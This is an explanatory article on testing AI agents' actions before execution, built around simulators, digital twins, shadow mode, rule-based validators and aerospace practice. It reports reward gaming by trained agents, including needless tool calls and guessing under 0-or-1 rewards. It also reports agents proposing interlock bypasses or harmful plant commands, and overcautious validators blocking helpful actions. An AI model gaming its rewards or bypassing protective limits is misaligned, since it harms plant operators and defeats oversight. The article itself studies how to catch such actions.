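# Testing AI agents' actions where real trials are costly: simulators, digital twins and shadow mode

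## What makes an action cheap to check, and what is missing elsewhere

An AI agent chooses actions and carries them out through tools, over many steps. It may edit files, send commands to a machine or place orders on an exchange. Where a mistake could do serious harm, engineers can check an action beforehand without a real trial. They can compute its consequences in a simulator, test the agent's choices against historical records, or feed the agent live data and record what it would have done. Chemical engineers, flight controllers and trading firms relied on such methods long before language models existed, mostly for controllers and strategies with one narrow job. It is much less clear how well the methods work for a general-purpose agent, which may propose almost any action.

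Actions are easiest to check in software. A coding agent given a bug report can change a few lines and run the project's test suite, a collection of small programs that compare what the code does with what it should do. It then reads which tests failed and changes the code again. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the company's coding agent, recommends always supplying such a check, because an agent without one stops when the work looks done and leaves the user to find the mistakes. Other feedback in software takes longer to arrive. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* puts the delay at minutes for automated checks on a shared server, days for a human tester and weeks for problems in the finished product.

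Four properties make the loop work. The test is quick. It is harmless, because the agent works on a copy of the project that it can throw away. It is repeatable, because the agent can restore the same files and try something else, or try a hundred things on a hundred copies. Finally, the result is a close measure of whether the agent reached the goal. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, shows how programmers achieve this. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that each task has some tests that fail on the old code and pass only once the bug is gone, and others that pass both before and after, to catch a repair that breaks something else.

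Other writers have drawn up similar lists. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists agreement on what a good solution is, fast checking, many checks at once, little noise and a graded score. Andrej Karpathy, whom the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, asks for an environment that can be reset, allows many attempts and yields a reward. Neither list includes harmlessness, presumably because people who work with software seldom have to think about it. But their trials are harmless because they run on a disposable copy, and a coding agent with access to a company's live database lacks that protection.

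Wei also points out that advance work can make checking easier. Reading someone's code for errors is tedious, but once good test cases exist, anyone can check a new solution in seconds. Building a simulator of a chemical plant is the same kind of advance work, but there is much more of it.

### Verifiable rewards, and the gap between a passed check and the goal

Cheap checks have also changed how developers train models. A verifier is a procedure that scores an outcome automatically, such as a test suite or a proof checker. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, the model attempts many tasks, a verifier scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise, for a task $x$, as

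$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $y$ is a response and $\pi_\theta$ is the model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The reward $r$ is 1 if the verifier accepts the response and 0 otherwise, so the first term is the probability of passing the check. The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' responses differ.

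This takes many attempts. The settings for the 70-billion-parameter model in *Tulu 3* specified 400,000, and the run took 60 hours on 48 graphics processors, or roughly two attempts a second. If each attempt took half an hour on a single chemical plant, the same number would take almost 23 years.

The formula contains $r$ but not the goal itself, so a response can earn a 1 without being what anyone wanted. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the evaluation organisation METR, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. About half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge, even after adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that the projects had already merged). Some of the rejected patches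 were only untidy, but others broke different code or failed to fix the bug. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the exact share is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The reason for the gap remains, however, because a test suite covers only what somebody thought to test.

Sometimes the tests themselves are wrong. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers and AI agents audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and the company estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Overly strict tests rejected correct programs because they required details that the task never mentioned, while tests that checked too little accepted incomplete work.

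Training an agent on a check can teach it to exploit any gap between what the check measures and what the agent is meant to do. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, warns that a reward a program can compute exactly may still be easy to game. One of Verma's search agents was rewarded only for word overlap between its answer and the correct one. It ended up making large numbers of needless tool calls, and its training collapsed. *Tulu 3* reports a milder version of the problem. With a weaker penalty for drifting from its starting point, the model drifted further and its average score across all evaluations usually fell.

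A reward of 0 or 1 also encourages guessing, because a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" both score zero. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on factual questions. The earlier model left 480 unanswered, while its successor, which had gone through heavy reinforcement learning, left only 81. The successor did better on the questions that both attempted (34.6% correct against 27.5%), but its accuracy on the extra questions it answered was modest. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of training can have the same effect. The problem matters more outside software. A coding agent that guesses badly can run the tests again, but for an agent in a control room, "call the operator" is often the best action available, and training should not discourage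 it.

### A plant, a spacecraft and a market

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compares ways of checking an agent's commands on a simulated distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by boiling them. If the cooling at the top weakens, less vapour condenses and the pressure rises until a protective system shuts the plant down. An agent might propose reducing the feed, but operators can tell whether the reduction is large enough only as temperatures, levels and pressures respond, which takes far longer than a unit test. On a real column, a wrong guess can stop production, and nobody can return the column to its earlier state to try a different reduction. *OperAItor* also notes that an agent may identify the fault correctly and still recommend a step that brings the shutdown forward. The result is at least fairly clear, because the plant either keeps running within its limits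 or doesn't.

A spacecraft that fires its engine to correct its course can't recover the propellant, and there is usually no spare vehicle. If it is near Mars, its radio signals take about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Earth, so controllers learn of a fault minutes after it happens. But physicists know the equations for motion through empty space extremely well, and radio tracking measures the new course precisely. Most of the uncertainty is about the vehicle, such as whether a valve will stick or the software will enter an unexpected mode.

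An order to sell a large block of shares is harder to check than it seems. An exchange can execute it in a fraction of a second and record the price exactly, but the money is real, and other traders notice the selling and adjust, so the first half of the order changes the price of the second. Nobody can rerun the market without the order to see what would have happened. The profit on one trade is also poor evidence about the decision behind it, since the price might have moved that way regardless.

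In all three fields, real trials are neither harmless nor repeatable, though they vary in speed and in how closely their results reflect the goal. A faster plant or radio link would therefore not solve the problem. These fields need a way to test actions where an agent can make many mistakes without doing harm.

### What stands in for the real trial

A simulator is a program that computes an action's consequences in place of the real ones. A rollout is one run of the simulator forward from a given state under given actions. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, call the output a simulation trace, a record of how the simulated system behaves over time. For the feed cut, a rollout would give the column's pressure minute by minute. Engineers usually write simulators from physical equations. A world model does the same job, but it is a machine-learning system that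 has learned from data how the environment responds to actions.

A digital twin is a simulator of one particular system, kept up to date with live measurements from it. An ordinary simulator can show what happens in a column of this type when the cooling weakens, while a twin can do this for the actual column, starting from its current temperatures and half-fouled condenser.

Replay tests an agent on records of the past. A backtest, for example, runs a strategy on recorded data and adds up how it would have done. The data are real, which is a great advantage over a simulator, but they contain only what followed from the decisions people took. If no operator ever cut the feed by half, the records don't show what a cut by half would do. Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods meant to get around this limit by using records of one decision-maker's decisions to estimate how another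 would have done.

In shadow mode, the agent receives live inputs, and a program records its proposed actions without carrying them out. The test doesn't show what those actions would have caused, so someone has to judge them another way, such as by comparing them with what the human operator did.

A simulator's fidelity is how closely its predictions match the real system for the question at hand, so the same simulator can have high fidelity for pressure and low fidelity for product purity. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between an agent's performance in simulation and in reality. Liu and David trace the gap to idealised assumptions in simulators, which leave out friction, air resistance or sensor delays and produce data without the noise and rare events of real operation.

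### Three uses of a simulator

People use simulators to train an agent, to evaluate it before release, and to check a single proposed action. These uses tolerate different errors, so a simulator that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

Training is the most exposed to simulator error because the agent makes huge numbers of attempts and keeps whatever earns reward, including behaviour that succeeds only because the simulator is wrong. A common remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings during training so that the agent cannot depend on any one of them. Liu and David cite a case in which developers randomised the size, mass and friction of objects in simulation, and the learned skill carried over to a physical robotic hand.

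A much cruder simulator can still be worth building if nobody intends to deploy what the agent learns in it. In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, Jiang recalls suggesting a simulator for a wireless network project. A collaborator replied that modelling the reflections of the radio beams would be a research project in itself. The collaborator was thinking of an accurate replica in which to train the final agent. (Jiang calls this a "digital twin" even without live measurements, which is a looser use of the term than the one above.) Jiang wanted a rough sandbox for debugging the whole procedure, from data collection to final evaluation, before anyone tried it on the real network.

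The distinction also determines which shortcuts are fair. The game-playing algorithm Go-Explore solved a notoriously hard video game by resetting the emulator to places it had already reached, and researchers argued over whether that was cheating. Jiang's view is that it depends on the intended application. Resets are legitimate if the agent can train in an accurate simulator, but a simulated test that uses them is misleading if the agent must learn in a real system that has no reset.

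Evaluation before release measures how often an agent succeeds or does damage across many situations. A simulator with a consistent bias may still rank two agents correctly, but one that omits rare faults will make both look safe. Jiang's remark about rough simulators also applies here. They can rule out what never had a chance of working, but success in them does not guarantee success in the real world.

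During operation, a validator accepts or rejects each proposed action before it is carried out. This differs from a verifier, which scores outcomes. A validator may use a simulator, fixed rules or another language model. If it uses a simulator, the predictions need to be right only for this system, from its current state, for as long as the action matters. Training requires more of a simulator, but validation has a deadline because the real system keeps changing while the rollout runs. A validator can also fail by being too cautious. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that overly restrictive acceptance rules may block the action that would have saved the plant.

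### Five conditions for a useful check

Whether a check beforehand is worth much depends on five conditions.

1. Someone can predict the consequences over the needed horizon, meaning the time until the effects that matter have appeared. For a feed cut the horizon may be under an hour. Wei's example of the opposite is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence and which takes years to assess.
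2. The current state is open to observation or copying. A coding agent can duplicate a project exactly. A plant's sensors may be biased, and a trader cannot see what other traders intend.
3. The set of actions is bounded. An operator's console offers pumps to start and setpoints to change, and engineers can make sure their model covers each of them. A general-purpose agent with a computer can write any program or send any message, which is why developers are building simulators of computer operations too.
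4. The world neither reacts to the agent nor changes faster than people update the model. Planets meet this condition. Markets violate both halves of it.
5. The outcome is measurable, by something close enough to the goal that a good score means a good result. The rejected patches in METR's study show how a check can fall short even in software.

The methods depend on these conditions to different degrees. Shadow mode can record a proposal without predicting its consequences, but the record is of little use without an independent way to judge the proposal. A backtest depends heavily on the fourth condition, since recorded prices cannot change in response to a new order. Where prediction is weak, people add protections that work without it. An interlock is an independent device or rule that blocks or stops an action when a limit is reached, like the pressure shutdown on the column. A staged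 release is a real trial on a scale at which the agent's operators can tolerate a failure. The agent acts on a small share of cases first, and the operators increase the share as results come in.

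## Running a proposed action through a plant model first

Many refineries and chemical plants already consult a model of the process before each adjustment. The method, called model predictive control, dates from the 1970s. The controller estimates the plant's current state from its sensors, then predicts how the plant would respond to different sequences of moves over a fixed horizon. It picks the best sequence that stays within limits and applies only the first move. Then it takes new measurements and repeats the cycle, often once a minute.

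At time $t$, with an estimated state $\hat{x}_t$, the controller chooses moves $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ to minimise

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k, u_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_0 = \hat{x}_t,\;\; x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k),\;\; x_k \in X,\;\; u_k \in U.$$

Here $f$ is the model of the plant, $\ell$ is the penalty for a given state and move, $N$ is the length of the horizon, and $X$ and $U$ are the sets of states and moves that the engineers allow. Engineers can use an imperfect model because they discard every planned move after the first. Forecast errors tend to grow with the length of the forecast, and the next measurement corrects the forecast before its later, less accurate part matters.

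A controller of this kind works from a model and an objective that engineers fixed in advance, so it can't use information such as a logbook note that the spare pump sounded rough last week. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, argue that a language-model agent adds most when recovery from a fault depends on plant knowledge that nobody has turned into rules. They consider an agent the wrong tool when a rule table already covers the fault or the process needs a reaction within milliseconds. In their design, the conventional controllers keep running the plant, and the agent only changes the controllers' targets or the operating mode.

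### From a proposal to a decision

The tutorial describes the core of the loop with two expressions:

$$\hat{a}_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p_t), \qquad z_t = V(x_t, \hat{a}_t, \mathcal{K}, \mathcal{M}).$$

The language model $\pi_\theta$ receives a prompt $p_t$ containing the plant's state, the suspected fault, relevant plant knowledge and the reasons for any earlier rejections. It proposes an action $\hat{a}_t$. The validator $V$ checks the proposal using the state $x_t$, a store of plant knowledge $\mathcal{K}$ and a model $\mathcal{M}$, which can be anything from a table of permitted transitions to a digital twin. If the verdict $z_t$ is "accept", the action goes to the plant. Otherwise the agent tries again, and if it runs out of attempts, a fallback that engineers designed beforehand takes over.

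Unlike model predictive control, this method has no optimiser to search systematically through the possible moves. The validator tests only the few that the language model proposes, so even an accurate simulator is little help if none of them is good.

*OperAItor*, the distillation study by Vyas and Mercangöz, includes a digital-twin validator that works as follows.

1. The validator copies the plant's state at the moment of decision, along with any active fault. The copy contains no information about when the fault will end.
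2. It simulates 30 minutes of operation under the proposed action, and another 30 minutes under "no action".
3. It looks for full recovery. Whatever was wrong must return to normal and stay there for at least two minutes, without crossing a protective limit or setting off a new high-priority alarm. A proposal that achieves this goes to the plant.
4. If the proposal falls short, the agent receives the reason and may revise it. It has four attempts in all.
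5. If no attempt brings full recovery, the validator ranks the proposals against "no action". A run without a plant stop beats a run with one, and a late stop beats an early one. After that come the number of unresolved problems and the time spent outside the acceptable range. The best proposal goes to the plant only if it beats doing nothing. Otherwise the validator withholds them all.

The comparison with "no action" matters because a plant with a serious fault may stop even if the agent does nothing. In that case, a predicted stop is no reason to reject an action, and delaying the stop by 20 minutes may give somebody time to fix the fault. In one series of runs, the validator accepted the first proposal in only 3% of decisions, so the outcome depended almost entirely on revisions and the final ranking.

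### Twenty faults and five validators

The plant in *OperAItor* exists only as a program. It turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a reactor, then purifies the acetone in a ten-tray distillation column. The model has 113 variables, eight conventional control loops, 22 alarms and 11 interlocks, six of which stop the plant. Vyas and Mercangöz changed the chemistry so that the reaction runs in a liquid at about 63 °C, whereas the industrial process uses much hotter gas.

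The agent can do roughly what a human at a console can. It can change a controller's target, change the feed rate, start a spare pump, request an auxiliary operation such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. A plan may contain at most three commands, and none can bypass an interlock.

In each of the 20 scenarios, a fault occurs ten minutes into the run. Ten scenarios have a single fault, such as a failed pump, a biased pressure sensor or a loss of cooling, and the other ten combine two or three. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 end in a plant stop.

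Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of handling the agent's proposals. The baseline checks only that the commands exist and lie within range. The second uses a separate call to the same language model to judge the proposal. The third uses the digital twin. The fourth uses ADMIT, a set of rule-based checks on evidence, authority and procedure, and the fifth adds a 30-minute simulation after those checks.

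They also tried two schedules. Under the repeated schedule, which they ran only with OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, the agent could make a new decision every five minutes while the monitoring system detected a fault. Under the event-driven schedule, it decided once when trouble appeared, and again only after a new top-priority alarm or another pump failure. They did 500 runs in total. The table gives the number of plant stops out of 20, with the average seconds per decision in brackets.

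| Model and schedule | No validator | Model as judge | Digital twin | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated | 9 (21) | 11 (29) | 5 (167) | 5 (42) | 6 (143) |
| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 7 (8) | 6 (20) | 7 (118) | 5 (28) | 7 (99) |
| Qwen3 8B, event-driven | 7 (66) | 7 (96) | 7 (336) | 8 (219) | 7 (398) |
| Mistral 7B, event-driven | 7 (76) | 7 (66) | 7 (405) | 7 (196) | 7 (361) |
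| Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven | 13 (138) | 15 (164) | 12 (109) | 7 (90) | 9 (191) |

(Vyas and Mercangöz also give savings in dollars, but an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop accounts for about 90% of the loss without an agent, so the dollar figures add little to the count of stops.)

The top row gives the strongest evidence for validation. The twin and the rules each cut the stops from nine to five, while the language-model judge raised them to eleven. The judge let through some actions that led to stops and blocked others that might have prevented them. It was the same model as the agent, read the same evidence and could not calculate where the liquid would go, so it could easily repeat the agent's mistakes. Schweidtmann and Demeyer (2026) make the same objection about plant design in *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI*. In their view, a reviewing agent built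 on the designing agent's model is not truly independent, and its opinion is evidence for a human reviewer rather than verification.

In the second row, the twin no longer has an advantage, as both configurations had seven stops. The unvalidated agent improved by two, perhaps because it made fewer decisions and so had fewer chances to do harm. The configuration with the twin got worse by two, perhaps because it replanned less often, and frequent replanning makes model predictive control tolerant of errors. Both explanations are guesses, because the diagnosis method and the feedback to the agent changed along with the schedule.

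Seven is also the most common number in the table. Nearly every configuration struggled with the same seven scenarios: four in which the condenser loses its cooling and three with a leaking drum. A count of seven probably means that the agent failed in those scenarios and succeeded in the rest. Of the other 11 scenarios that stop without an agent, eight involve a failed pump with a working spare. A reasonably capable model starts the spare without help from a simulator, so a validator has very little to improve.

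Some of the seven may be impossible to save with these controls. In a separate analysis, Vyas and Mercangöz searched for a single permitted command that would keep the plant within limits after a loss of condenser cooling, and found none in any of the four scenarios. A combination of commands might still work. If no combination does, the right response is to escalate to a human or shut the plant down in an orderly way, but a benchmark that counts stops gives no credit for either.

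With the rules switched on, Llama's stops fell from 13 to seven, the largest improvement in the table. Blocking harmful commands can't explain the improvement in the four scenarios with a single failed pump, because Llama had issued no commands in them without validation. With the rules, it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. ADMIT requires the agent to record its evidence, checks and reasons in a structured form, and returns specific complaints about what is missing. Vyas and Mercangöz think this may have guided a weak model towards a usable command, though the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the checks themselves.

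### The leaking drum

One scenario shows in detail what a simulation can catch. Vapour from the top of the column condenses and collects in a vessel called the reflux drum. Some of the liquid leaves as product, and the rest, the reflux, flows back into the column to keep the top cool and the product pure. If the drum runs nearly empty, an interlock stops the plant. The amount of liquid $M_d$ in the drum changes according to

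$$\dot{M}_d = F_{\text{cond}} - (R + D + F_{\text{leak}}),$$

where $F_{\text{cond}}$ is the flow from the condenser, $R$ the reflux, $D$ the product and $F_{\text{leak}}$ the leak.

In normal operation, $R$ is 80 kmol per hour and $D$ is about 73, and the condenser supplies both. Ten minutes into the run, a leak starts draining another 100 kmol per hour from the drum. As the level falls, the drum's own controller cuts the product flow $D$. Even with that flow at zero, the drum would lose about 27 kmol per hour if nothing else changed, so the controller can only slow the decline. Without an agent, the plant stopped at about minute 46.

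The unvalidated agent lowered the target for the drum's level. This narrowed the gap between the level and its target, but it also made the controller keep drawing product from a drum that was already low. The plant shut down at about minute 23. The agent's intervention had cut the time between leak and shutdown from 36 minutes to 13.

With the twin in place, the plant received a quite different action, which reduced the feed rate and raised the target temperature at the top of the column. A hotter top needs less reflux, so more liquid stayed in the drum, and the level held up until the leak's scheduled end. However, less reflux generally makes the acetone less pure. On a real plant the leak would not end on schedule, but the action would allow time for a repair.

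The length of the rollout matters here. A simulation that began at minute 12, for example, would end at minute 42, so it would include the stop caused by the lower target but miss the stop at minute 46 caused by doing nothing. "No action" would therefore look safer than it is, although the validator would still detect the unfixed problem through its other criteria.

Giving the agent more information worked poorly as a substitute for the check. Vyas and Mercangöz reran six scenarios that GPT-5 nano had failed, adding details of the control loops, an operating manual or a fuller description of the process. They also tried the larger GPT-5 mini. Results did not consistently improve, and in several trials both models kept proposing more reflux while the drum was draining.

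### What an exact copy hides

The twin in these experiments was a perfect copy of the plant, with the same equations and the same true state, including the active fault. The agent had to work out what was wrong from alarms and trends, but the validator's model already contained the fault. On a real plant, somebody has to specify which fault the twin should simulate. The rule-based diagnosis in *OperAItor* put a fault that was present at the top of its list in 14 of the 20 scenarios, so a twin that relied on the top suggestion would have simulated the wrong problem in the other six. All three diagnostic methods in the study included a true fault among their first three suggestions every time, so a validator could test an action against all three suggestions, using three times as much computation.

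The simulated plant was also paused while the agent and validator worked. That could matter when the reflux pump fails. Without intervention, the plant stops about seven minutes after the failure, and in a separate test the monitoring system took two minutes to confirm this fault, which leaves less than five minutes for a decision. With the twin, GPT-5 nano took two to three minutes on average and would usually have been in time, while Mistral 7B took nearly seven and would usually have been too late. A faster simulator or better hardware would help, since simulation took about 80% of GPT-5 nano's decision time with the twin on the event-driven schedule.

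Each combination of model, validator and scenario ran only once, so another sample from the same language model might close or widen the gap between five stops and seven. The models were also small by 2026 standards, so we can't tell from these results how often a frontier model would propose something that needs blocking. A stronger model would presumably start more spare pumps unaided. It's harder to guess whether it would also handle the leaking drum, because GPT-5 mini gained so little from extra information.

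An earlier experiment suggests what can happen when the process doesn't wait for the agent. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) had an agent control two small laboratory heaters, one with a fan blowing on it, to hold their average temperature steady. Decisions took an average of 12 seconds in a simulation that paused for the agent and 34 seconds on the real heaters. The real heaters kept running on the previous command while the agent revised its plan, so the temperatures drifted from what it expected and it needed more attempts.

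Control was also worse on the hardware than in simulation. GPT-3.5's average temperature error was about two-thirds larger, and a conventional controller's error more than tripled. Part of the increase came from variation in starting temperatures and room conditions in the laboratory. The simulation made both controllers look better than they were and exaggerated the conventional controller's lead.

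The heater experiment also shows why the rollout should come from a separate program and not from the language model's reasoning. When the language model forecast a heater's temperature over half a minute, its final value was 3.3 °C too high. From second 3 to second 30, the physical equations gave a rise of about half a degree, while the language model's forecast rose by 3.7 °C. In other examples it left out heat loss or tried to cover the whole interval in one large step.

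### Simulation and rule checks compared

ADMIT is the main alternative to simulation in *OperAItor*, and *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The paper notes that an agent may diagnose a problem correctly and still propose a step that breaks a procedure, relies on a faulty sensor or exceeds its authority. An agent may also do the right thing without having found the cause, by holding steady and calling for help.

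The agent therefore submits a structured record with each proposal, and the record passes through a series of gates. T0 checks that it is complete and refers to things that exist. T1 checks that the evidence is real and current. In *OperAItor* this means the evidence must appear in a trusted log of measurements and alarms, and the language model's own diagnosis doesn't count. T2 checks whether the record addresses the relevant hazard. T3 covers authority, operating mode, required procedures and whether the action is reversible. T4, optional in *OperAItor*, adds a prediction of the physical consequences.

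A proposal that fails any gate is ineligible, however well it does elsewhere. "Verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as proper actions when the evidence is poor or the agent lacks authority. This avoids the incentive to guess, which a simple reward of 0 or 1 creates.

The first four gates catch problems that a physical simulation cannot. A simulator can predict the pressure after a valve opens, but it doesn't show whether the agent has permission to open it or whether anyone first verified the reading behind the decision. When Vyas and Mercangöz fed ADMIT deliberately inadmissible proposals, it blocked them in 12 of 20 cases. Of the blocked proposals, four were attempts to bypass a protective function, six were requests for drastic measures without the required evidence, and two omitted procedural steps.

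These gates don't check the physics. Lowering the drum's target is an ordinary command within the permitted range, and an agent could file a flawless record for it. Vyas and colleagues give a similar example in their tutorial, noting that a temperature target can be permitted but unreachable because the cooling valve is already fully open. Finding such problems requires calculating how the plant will behave over time.

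Simulation misses any effect that appears after the rollout ends, as well as anything the model leaves out. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Detection to Action* that a twin can test an action only against faults that someone has modelled beforehand. This is a problem because unfamiliar faults are one of the main reasons for wanting a language model in the control room.

Checking an action against the rules is generally faster than simulating it in the twin. With GPT-5 nano on the event-driven schedule, a decision took 8 seconds without a validator, 28 with the rules and 118 with the twin. The tutorial says rule checks use almost no resources, so an agent can retry many times, whereas simulation allows only a few retries. That is true of the check itself, but the model processed more text with the rules. Over the 20 scenarios, GPT-5 nano processed about 4.8 million tokens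 (fragments of text) with the rules, against 2.8 million with the twin.

In *OperAItor*, combining rules with simulation did worse than the rules alone in three rows of the table, the same in one and better only for Qwen3. A likely reason is that T4 rejects any proposal whose simulation crosses a protective limit, even if doing nothing would cross it sooner. The digital-twin validator can still dispatch an action that merely delays the stop. When every option is bad, a strict safety check can lead to inaction, which may be the worst option.

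The verdicts also depend on how well people write the rules. Misra and colleagues warn that incomplete procedures or wrong limits in a plant's profile can produce misleading verdicts, and that a pass is not a safety certificate. So far they have published two profiles, both from their own project. According to the tutorial, the largest cost of deployment is this kind of work, which involves collecting diagrams, interlock lists and fault catalogues and putting them into a form that software can use.

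### When a rejection helps

After a validator rejects an action, the plant still needs an acceptable one. *From Detection to Action* tested how well agents recover from rejection, using two small OpenAI models and a simulated reactor, with ten runs for each fault. The most revealing fault was a cooling valve stuck almost closed. GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable set of targets in all ten runs, typically after about two revisions. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four runs and never recovered when its first proposal was rejected.

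Both models received structured reasons for each rejection. Vyas and colleagues conclude that this feedback corrects occasional mistakes but can't make up for a model that doesn't understand the fault. A run counted as failed when the agent ran out of attempts, but a conventional fallback then took over and may have kept the reactor running. All the tests were simulated, and the average run lasted 40 to 50 seconds, which is acceptable for a slow process but too long for a fast one.

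Better feedback can save some of that time. According to the tutorial, a rejection that names the limit, the size of the violation and the equipment involved leads to a good proposal much sooner than a bare "no". It also recommends giving up when the same kind of failure keeps happening, rather than after a fixed number of attempts. For actions that unfold slowly, such as a gradual temperature change, it adds a second check during execution that compares the plant's actual path with the predicted one.

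### From advice to direct control

An agent introduced to a plant usually starts by only giving advice. ADMITBench distinguishes three levels of authority. An advisory agent may explain, recommend and escalate, but cannot issue commands. A supervised agent may propose limited corrective actions for a human to approve. A constrained autonomous agent may act within a fixed set of commands and operating limits. An agent can lose authority during an incident, for example when sensors become unreliable, but it can't gain authority by arguing that the situation requires it.

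*Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes a language-model advisory system, already in production, that summarises the condition of equipment and recommends maintenance. A separate program applies explicit rules to the same question, and the developers use disagreements between the two to find errors in the language model's reasoning. This check is cheap and needs no simulator, but it works only for judgements that can be expressed as rules.

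There is much less evidence of language-model agents directly controlling full-scale plants. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports the launch of a system for the petrochemicals company Borouge International, but a launch can't show how the software copes with faults over months of operation. The chemicals company Evonik reports in its own magazine that AI helps its Oxeno business save energy. That result comes from real plants, but it doesn't show how much authority the software has, because good advice to human operators can save energy too.

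Another option is to keep the language model out of live operation. In *LLM-Guided Contextual Action Evaluation for Operational Decisions in Industrial Processes* (2026), the policy that makes the operating decisions never calls the language model, so the model's reasoning time can't delay the process. This makes the system somewhat less flexible, because the model can't interpret unforeseen situations as they arise.

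The tutorial advises that an agent should never make the final decision to execute an action, even when it acts live. Every proposal goes through the validator, and the system logs the proposal, the context, the verdict and the outcome. Because a provider can change a cloud model without notice, operators also need to record exactly which version they are using. Before switching to a new one, they should replay a library of recorded faults and compare the validator's verdicts.

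### Which conditions a plant meets

A chemical plant meets most of the five conditions for a useful check. Engineers can predict its behaviour over tens of minutes from mass and energy balances, and they can measure the outcome. The agent's possible actions are limited, with five main kinds of command in *OperAItor*. The plant doesn't adapt strategically to the agent, and fouling or ageing equipment usually changes it slowly enough for engineers to update the model. The condition it meets least well is a known current state, because operators have to infer that state from imperfect sensors. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, also identifies as limits of the approach its dependence on precise digital representations and its continuing need for people in safety-critical situations.

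A general-purpose agent with a browser, a mailbox and a command line works in a setting that does not meet several of these conditions. No balance equation predicts how a supplier will answer an email. The agent can copy its own files, but not the other company's database or the intentions of the person reading the message. It can take a practically unlimited range of actions. People react to what it does, sometimes to exploit it. Success may be easy to measure for some tasks but a matter of opinion for others.

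Yet the language models in *OperAItor* were general-purpose too. GPT-5 nano has no special training in distillation, and a simulator could check its proposals because the console limited it to a few commands with known physical effects. Whether a simulator can check an agent's actions therefore depends at least as much on the interface and the process behind it as on the agent. If the same agent could also email a contractor to close a valve by hand, it could act on the plant without the action being tested in the twin first.

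## How aerospace tests commands and decides whether to trust a simulator

An agent that plans a Mars rover's route acts on the rover only through a file of commands, which ground teams can run on a simulated rover before they transmit it. Aerospace engineers have checked commands this way for decades, because they can't recall a command once a distant spacecraft has carried it out. They test in stages, and each stage replaces some of the simulation with real equipment.

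### From a modelled vehicle to a real one

Engineers first test the software on an ordinary computer, connected to a program that models the vehicle. The software reads simulated sensor values and issues a command, such as swivelling an engine nozzle by two degrees. The model calculates how the vehicle would move over the next few milliseconds, which determines the next sensor values. Engineers call this a closed loop because each command affects what the software receives later. In an open-loop test, they feed in prepared signals that the commands don't affect. Closed-loop runs reveal faults of logic and control, such as an autopilot that overcorrects until the vehicle tumbles. Engineers can repeat them thousands of times with different winds and engine strengths. But runs on an ordinary computer can miss faults that depend on the flight computer's speed, memory or wiring.

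In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the software runs on the actual flight computer, connected to as many other real units as possible. A program still simulates the vehicle and its surroundings, but it now has to run in real time. This stage catches calculations that finish too late, crossed wires, and mismatched message formats between units. Some equipment can be only partly included. For example, engineers can rotate a motion sensor on a turntable, but no test bench can reproduce a rocket's sustained acceleration, so they have to inject artificial signals into the sensor's electronics. This stage may also reuse the vehicle model from the previous stage, in which case an error in that model, such as the wrong air resistance, will make both stages give the same wrong answer.

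Flight is the first real test of that model. Test pilots begin in mild conditions and compare the measurements with the predictions. If the two agree, they fly a little faster or higher, or turn a little more tightly. If not, engineers correct the model before the pilots go further. Test pilots call this envelope expansion, after the flight envelope, the range of conditions in which an aircraft can fly safely. It works because an aircraft's behaviour usually changes gradually between neighbouring conditions, and because engineers can spot dangerous trends early. For instance, a vibration may die away more slowly at each higher speed, well before the speed at which it would tear off a wing. A rocket can't expand its envelope this way, because its first launch passes through nearly every condition in a few minutes.

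According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket's developers intended each level of testing to check what the previous level could not. This approach works only if someone tracks what each level left unchecked.

### Two drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres near the rim of Jezero crater, along routes planned by Anthropic's language model Claude. Human drivers had planned Mars rovers' routes for the previous 28 years. Signals between Earth and Mars take too long for drivers to steer a rover by remote control, so they send a plan and see the result only afterwards.

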